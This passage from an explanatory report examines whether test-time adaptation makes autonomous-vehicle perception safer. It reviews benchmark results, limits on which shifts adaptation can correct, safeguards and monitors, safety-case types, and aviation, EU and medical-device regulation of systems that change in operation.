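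They first tested it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with severely corrupted images. They report recovery, the share of the lost performance that adaptation restores. For example, heavy noise raised UniAD's average distance from the recorded car's path from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25, a recovery of about 30 per cent. The table gives averages over six models.

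| Condition | Lost trajectory accuracy recovered | Rise in collision rate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Motion blur with position and heading errors | 22.0% | 30.4% |

These averages weight every model equally, even those that lost little accuracy. In noise, CoIRL-AD lost only about 2 centimetres of accuracy and recovered 95 per cent of it, while ST-P3 lost 2 metres and recovered 34 per cent. Without CoIRL-AD, the average trajectory recovery in noise falls from 36.4 to 24.7 per cent.

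Both the motion term and the rejection test matter. When UniAD was tested under noise, Tent with its original entropy objective recovered 2 per cent of the lost trajectory accuracy. It recovered 16 per cent after Fang and colleagues added the motion term, and P²-TTA recovered 30 per cent. Without the rejection test, P²-TTA still improved the trajectories, but the collision rate was slightly higher than with no adaptation.

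The motion check would be less independent in operation than it is in recorded driving. In recorded driving, a competent driver with a clear view of the road steers the car, not the model, so the car's actual motion is close to a label. In operation, the motion would result from the model's own plans. If the model failed to detect a worker and the car drove towards him as planned, the check would show no error.

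Tests in which the model steers are therefore more informative. In the simulator Bench2Drive, five models drove ten routes with heavy noise, and adaptation raised all their driving scores, by 4 to 9 points out of 100. TransFuser++ collided on four routes instead of seven, but two other models collided on as many routes as before, seven and eight. These results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because where Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score.

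On NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, a simulator carries out each planned path and scores it out of 100 for safety, comfort and progress (PDMS). With adaptation, seven models recovered an average of 9.3 per cent of the points they had lost to noise. They gained between 0.2 and 0.8 points, while most had lost about 10 or more. The system could make only one update before each plan, so adaptation had little time to work.

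Fang and colleagues also tested a real change of location. A model trained only on data from Boston had a collision rate of 0.01 per cent there and 0.45 per cent in One-North, a district of Singapore. Adaptation lowered the One-North rate to 0.25 per cent. In Holland Village, another Singapore district, it lowered the rate only from 0.51 to 0.47 per cent.

The method depends on accurate positioning. With position errors of about 1 metre, UniAD recovered 57 per cent of its trajectory accuracy. It recovered 4 per cent with errors of about 2 metres and none with errors of 4 metres. Results in some scenes also got worse after adaptation, even when the positions were correct.

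None of this shows whether P²-TTA would avoid collapse, because the nuScenes tests restore the original model at the start of each scene and the published results over time cover only 35 frames. Fang and colleagues leave several problems to future work, including how to decide when to start, pause and resume adaptation.

### Which shifts can these methods correct?

Test-time adaptation works best on a covariate shift that lasts for some time and changes many inputs similarly, such as fog, sensor noise or a dirty lens. The classes must also remain distinguishable. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, no adjustment to the network will enable it to detect the person.

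Frozen features from a large pretrained model may be a simpler remedy for shifts of this kind. In the tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues described earlier, such features removed about nine tenths of the loss caused by unfamiliar weather and lighting. This result is not directly comparable with those of Fang and colleagues, who used different models and corruptions. But a developer would probably do better to choose robust features first and use adaptation only for the loss that remains.

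Label shift is harder to correct because a change in the mix of classes can look like a change in the weather, as it did outside the stadium. Concept shift can be impossible to correct without labels. For example, no amount of unlabelled data will show that the correct response to the cropped pictures of fixed and hand-held stop signs has changed.

Adaptation without labels also cannot teach a model a class that was missing from its training data. A network that can output only "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "road sign" has no correct label for a horse, and lowering the entropy of its predictions makes it more confident in a wrong one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a few methods that raise the entropy instead. One of them, AUTO, updates the model on inputs that seem to belong to an unknown class. This could make the model's confidence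 appropriately low when it classifies the horse, but the model still could not identify it.

Adaptation may still fail on the worker in the yellow vest, who belongs to a familiar class but has an unfamiliar appearance. One person barely changes the averages over a whole street. If the classifier has labelled the worker a road sign, entropy minimisation strengthens that answer, and a teacher copied from the same model will probably give the same label. Adaptation also has very little time to work. Tent's update normally affects only the next batch, and in Fang and colleagues' frame-by-frame results, P²-TTA recovered nothing during the first five frames of a scene.

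## Does adapting in operation make a system safer, and can it be approved?

A vehicle that scores higher on foggy images after adapting is safer only if it keeps the abilities it had before, and its developer must be able to show that it has. The case for adapting in operation is still serious, mainly because adapting this way is fast.

### The case for adaptation

In the earlier invented example, the expected number of events in a fleet of 4,000 cars was 6.3 during the 79 days that a central correction took. If every car corrected itself within a day, the expected number would be 0.08. Test-time adaptation can update a model in a fraction of a second, so the exposure could in principle be even shorter.

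However, current methods correct only part of the error. In recorded drives, P²-TTA reversed about a quarter of the rise in collision rate. If adaptation removed a quarter of the fleet's events from the first day, 4.7 events would remain, and the developer would still have to correct the model centrally.

A vehicle can also adapt when it has no link to its developer, as is usually the case for an underwater glider. Some shifts affect only one vehicle. If a knock slightly misaligns one car's camera, retraining the other 3,999 cars would be pointless. Other shifts affect only one area. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, imagine a parcel robot in a city that paints the edges of some pavements bright red to stop cars from parking. The robot may no longer be able to find the edge, and the city may give little warning.

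Weyns (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, argues more generally that systems are becoming so complex that people will eventually be unable to manage their evolution by hand. But Weyns also points out that a self-adaptive system can handle only the conditions its design allows for. The methods described earlier share this limit, because each assumes something about how the domain can change. Adaptation therefore reduces how much designers need to foresee, but they still have to anticipate the kinds of change the system will face.

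Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) take a more modest view of test-time adaptation than the Bristol and Thales group. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, they regard it as a temporary measure that extends a model's useful life until the developer has to take the model offline and retrain it.

### What would show a gain in safety?

Suppose a fleet has ten injury crashes a year, one of which comes from misclassification in new domains. If adaptation halves the rate of misclassification crashes, it prevents one crash every two years. Making the other nine crashes 6 per cent more frequent cancels that gain. A test that covers only the new domain would not detect that increase.

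Comparing crash counts would probably take too long to show whether adaptation makes vehicles safer. Two such fleets, one with adaptation and one without, would have to run side by side for about 300 years before the expected difference in crashes was twice the random variation. Developers therefore need tests in which the relevant situations occur more often than in normal driving. The adapting model has to control the vehicle in these tests, because a better output on a recorded image may not change what the vehicle does. The tests also need to include familiar conditions and the change back from fog to clear air, and to run long enough to reveal whether the model collapses. The comparison should include a vehicle that keeps its original model and slows down.

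No published test seems to meet this standard. The closest are the simulated drives by Fang and colleagues, in which one model collided on three fewer routes out of ten but two others collided as often as before. Even if no route got worse for the first model, chance alone would make all three changes improvements one time in eight. Singh and colleagues tested adaptation on physical robots but measured how often the robots completed an action, not how often they caused harm. No field trial appears to have shown that vehicles have fewer accidents when they adapt on the road.

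### The tested model is no longer the one running

Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which independent testers verify a model before deployment. If the model then changes on the road, it runs in a form that those testers have not verified.

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the conditions a model can really handle may differ from those its developers wrote down, in ways a person would not guess. For example, YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. If an update, even a well-meant one, substantially alters the conditions the model can handle, the safety measures built around the model need updating too. Ryan and McDermid have in mind updates that engineers make, but when a car updates itself, nobody is there to notice that the measures no longer fit.

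Supporters of adaptation can reasonably reply that the original model's test results come from the development domain, so they are weak evidence of how it will perform in a new one. Once the domain has changed, neither the original nor the adapted model has been tested in the conditions it faces. This reply works only while the new conditions last. When the original conditions return, for example when fog lifts, the test results apply again to the original model but not to the adapted one.

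### Vehicles in a fleet diverge

With central retraining, every mile the fleet drives is evidence about the same model, so the fleet of 4,000 could cover the 15 million miles in the earlier example in 38 days. A car with its own model would need about 400 years to drive that far.

The developer could instead test the adaptation procedure itself, using the whole fleet's miles to measure its average performance. But an average can hide a few cars that perform badly. If each car updates its model ten times a day and one update in 100,000 is dangerous, a dangerous update will occur somewhere in the fleet every two or three days.

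Divergence also makes accidents harder to investigate, because engineers need the exact parameters that were in use. This is manageable for methods that change only a small share of the parameters. The values that P²-TTA alters in UniAD take up about 120 kilobytes, so a car could save a copy regularly, while a copy of the whole network would take more than 500 megabytes.

Some divergence might even help, because cars with different models might not all fail together. In the 2026 construction-zone events, many Waymo cars with the same software failed on the same nights, probably at the same closures. This benefit is speculative, though, because cars that start from the same model and adapt on the same street would probably change in similar ways.

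### A wrong update may go unnoticed

Most driving is uneventful, so a car can get worse for a long time before it has an accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses a similar problem in aviation called practical drift. Operators relax one precaution after another to improve performance, and because no accident follows, they do not notice that the risk has risen above the level the regulator approved. Denney and Pai warn that self-adapting software may create new ways for this to happen.

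They propose measuring the precautions as well as the accidents. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations, so departures are too rare to be a useful warning. An operator can also count how often a particular safeguard fails, such as the one that disengages the network when it performs badly. These failures should happen more often than departures, so a change in their rate would show up sooner. For a car, hard braking and sudden changes in an object's label might serve the same purpose. But neither would occur if the car failed to detect a pedestrian it would have passed safely anyway.

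### Manipulated inputs can steer learning

A misleading object can fool an ordinary classifier, but the classifier recovers when the object is gone. If the classifier adapts in operation, a misleading input can also affect how it classifies other inputs. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small share of malicious images in a batch caused adapting models to misclassify unaltered images in the same batch.

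In the fog example, the recentring classifier sets its threshold at the average of recent readings, which is 1 in clear air. If a tenth of the readings came from planted objects with a reading of 6, the threshold would rise to 1.5, and the classifier would miss 31 per cent of pedestrians instead of 16 per cent.

The developer could limit the damage by moving the threshold only halfway to the new average. The classifier would then miss 23 per cent of pedestrians under the same manipulation. But in real fog, it would miss 31 per cent, compared with 16 per cent with full recentring. Such limits protect against manipulation but also weaken adaptation to real changes, because the system cannot distinguish a planted change from a real one.

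### What the safeguards can guarantee

The simplest safeguard is a **limit on parameter change**. It keeps the model's parameters within a set range, but the model's answers can still change a lot. For example, a final layer might compute a score as a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each between −1 and 1. If every weight may move by 0.005, the score can move by 5, which is enough to raise a probability from 1 to 60 per cent. P²-TTA keeps each parameter close to a moving average of its past values, so the permitted range can drift. The penalty in DIRA discourages large changes but sets no hard limit.

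**Returning to the original model** gives a firmer guarantee, because it restores exactly the model the developer tested. Ghobrial and colleagues point out that a system can always keep a copy on board. A regular reset also limits how long a bad update can last. With ten updates a second and a reset every 1,000 updates, a bad update lasts at most 100 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 1.7 miles. However, the original model is the one that was failing in the new domain.

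A vehicle can also give the adapted model a **trial without control**, running it alongside the original while the original steers, so that the adapted model can do no harm during the trial. The vehicle needs enough computing power for both, though, and without labels it cannot determine which model is right when they disagree. The prototype by Goodman and colleagues keeps a stored test set on board to check for forgetting, and can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. Such a test is useful but can miss rare mistakes. If an adapted model makes no new mistakes on 1,000 independent stored images, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it makes them on fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar images. At ten images a second, that could still mean a new mistake every half minute. The trial also delays use of the adapted model, and speed was the main argument for adapting on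 the vehicle.

**Fixed runtime safety checks** can offer the strongest guarantee. Ghobrial and colleagues suggest them as one way to keep an evolving classifier within its safety requirements. Diemert and Weber give the example of a water heater whose outflow must not stay above 90 °C for more than two seconds. A separate monitor measures the temperature, and closes a valve and cuts the power in time to prevent this. As long as the monitor works and the adaptation cannot affect it, the outflow will stay within that limit however badly the heater's controller adapts.

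A thermometer can detect the heater's hazard directly, but a car has no equivalent instrument for most of its hazards. A lidar-based brake could stop a car from hitting a solid object regardless of how the classifier labels it, which would protect the worker in the yellow vest if the lidar detected him. But it would not make the car wait at the worker's hand-held stop sign. Adaptation is therefore easier to justify for some of a classifier's tasks than for others.

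### Estimating risk without labels

The last safeguard is a statistical monitor, such as the one Schirmer and colleagues designed for models that adapt without labels. It raises an alarm when the model's average error since monitoring began is too far above its error in the original domain.

The monitor cannot observe errors, so it uses the model's confidence, and counts an answer as doubtful if its confidence is below a threshold. Every error is either doubtful or confident, which gives an exact identity:

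error rate = doubtful answers − doubtful but right + confident but wrong

Each term is a share of the inputs. The monitor can measure only the first. It replaces the second with the share of answers that were doubtful but right in the original domain, where labels exist, and drops the third. If 30 per cent of answers are now doubtful, and 8 per cent were doubtful but right in the original domain, the error rate is at least 30 − 8 = 22 per cent.

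This lower limit is valid if the share of correct answers given with low confidence has grown by no more than the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Schirmer and colleagues recalculate the confidence threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled images from the original domain, because methods such as Tent make a model more confident whether or not it is right. They also allow for sampling error with a method that stays valid however long the monitor runs. With their settings, the monitor has at most a 20 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, meaning an alarm when the average error has risen by no more than 5 percentage points.

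In tests with heavy noise on ImageNet images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison, and it stayed silent on clean images. It also went off when Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made Tent collapse, so that the model put every image in the same class. With two methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence was an unreliable signal, and the alarm failed under severe noise. Another signal, the distance between an image's features and those typical of the nearest class, worked better. The tests used photographs, yearbook portraits and satellite images, but no driving data.

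The guarantee covers false alarms, but a passenger would care more about missed ones. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the dropped term grows and the calculated lower limit falls far below the true error. The limit is still valid, but the monitor does not raise an alarm. If a classifier confidently labelled the worker a road sign, that error would not contribute to an alarm.

Averaging also delays the alarm. If a model runs for 10,000 batches with an error of 10 per cent and the error then jumps to 50 per cent, the average needs about 1,430 more batches to pass 15 per cent, even with perfect labels. Restarting the monitor regularly would shorten the delay but create more chances for a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where a late alarm is much worse than a false one, as it would be in a car. Their guarantee also assumes independent inputs,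 but consecutive camera frames are not independent.

### Safety cases for systems that change

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually complete it before release. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types by what the safety case must show about them. The examples in the table apply these types to a vehicle.

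| Type | What the safety case must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation cannot affect any safety-critical function | A delivery robot adapts its voice control to a local accent |
| I | Every option is safe throughout the operational domain | A car chooses among several models, each tested in all conditions |
| II | Every option is safe under stated conditions, and the system checks that they hold | A car loads a fog model that is safe only in fog |
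| III | The system can assess new options itself while operating | A car changes its classifier's parameters with DIRA or Tent |

Adaptation can be Type I even if it involves learning. For example, a car could learn which of several fully tested models works best on a street. This would be Type I because even a poor choice would be safe. Parameter changes can also be Type I if the developer has shown that every value in the permitted range is safe. That is feasible for a heater controller with three settings, but hardly for a network with millions of weights.

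Type II seems to suit a vehicle with a separate module for each kind of weather. Checking the conditions is the hard part, because a car that mistakes smoke for fog would load the wrong module. Diemert and Weber also require each Type II adaptation to narrow the permitted conditions further. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude a car that switches to its fog module and back, so the definition may need loosening for vehicles.

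DIRA and the test-time methods belong to Type III. Before release, the developer must show that the adaptation is reasonably safe, that the onboard procedure for assessing new options is suitable, and that the system will not apply an option it has assessed as unsafe. In operation, the system adds its own test results to the safety case and tracks warning signs. In Diemert and Weber's example, a water heater with a neural network tests each new network in a set of simulations before using it. If the water then spends too long within 5 per cent of the 90 °C limit, the heater resets its controller.

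Leahy and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which a system assesses how much a change has weakened its original verification and then runs new tests on itself. They point out that someone then has to verify the part of the system that does this. For a classifier on the road, that part would also need to recognise correct answers in a domain for which it has no labels. Diemert and Weber have so far tried their classification only on the water heater and accept that it needs much more validation.

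### What regulators accept

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the clearest official distinction between learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, and learning AI, which continues to change. The American aviation regulator first released the roadmap in August 2024, according to slides from the FAA (2024). A developer may use data from service to train a new version of a learned system, but each version has to go through safety assurance. Nobody can do this for every version of a learning system, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats assuring the learning process as a research subject and thinks it may require new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

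EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and leaves out learning in operation. Even for frozen models, EASA will at first exclude the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels if the model was trained with labels. If it was trained without labels, EASA will accept only the level for functions whose failure would have minor effects.

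These positions are unlikely to change quickly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research that ended in 2024, reports that it is still uncertain how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence.

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, such as when a model trains on its own predictions. Under Article 43, changes do not require a new conformity assessment if the provider defined them in advance and the initial assessment covered them, because they do not count as a substantial modification.

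The Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly indirectly, through the rules for each sector. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes the rule on feedback loops but not the rule on changes defined in advance, so aircraft developers cannot assume that the second rule will apply to them. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

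The rules for road vehicles described earlier are also poorly suited to adaptation in operation. UN Regulation 156 and China's rules both require manufacturers to take certain steps before releasing an update, but when a car changes its own machine-learning model, there is no release before which to take them. In the United States, a manufacturer could probably sell such a car without prior federal approval, but would still be responsible for any safety defect the car acquired.

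Medical device regulation offers a working model for approving changes in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for changes that differ between hospitals.

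A similar plan for a car might let its classifier recalculate its normalisation statistics within a fixed range, subject to a stated test. The developer would specify the permitted changes and the conditions for accepting them, without having to name every new domain. The test is the harder part to transfer, because a hospital can often establish the correct diagnosis later and use it to check the software, whereas a car rarely receives the correct label for something it misclassified.

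### Vehicles propose changes and the developer decides

In a middle course, vehicles detect unfamiliar inputs in operation, but only the developer changes the model they run on. The vehicles save these inputs and perhaps train a trial model that never controls the vehicle. The developer collects the results, obtains correct labels, tests a combined update for regressions and releases it to the whole fleet. In the FAA's terms, this is still learned AI, because every model in use has gone through safety assurance.

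This arrangement addresses several of the objections. The vehicles run a tested model, the fleet's miles again count as evidence about a single model, and people can look for manipulated inputs before they affect any vehicle. The labelling effort no longer grows with the number of cars. The developer might still miss planted data among thousands of genuine examples, but it has more time than a single car does and can compare data from more vehicles.

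This approach is slower because the developer still has to diagnose the error and validate the correction, which took Waymo weeks in the construction-zone case. Local training might shorten the search for useful examples, but it would not shorten the validation much. Until the correction is ready, the vehicles have to slow down, avoid the conditions where the error occurs or ask for help. They could also switch between modules the developer has already tested, which would give them some of the speed of adaptation in conditions the developer foresaw.

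A vehicle with a poor connection can still be updated remotely if the update is small. The underwater glider mentioned earlier would need days to download a whole model, but it could receive an update the size of P²-TTA's in about seven minutes. Sending 100 compressed 50-kilobyte images for people to label would take about four and a half hours. Learning on board has a clearer advantage when a vehicle has no contact at all during its mission, or when the fault is specific to that vehicle. The risk to people may also be lower in these cases, at least for a glider in open water. The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI in lower-risk uses first, and suggests starting with small drones.
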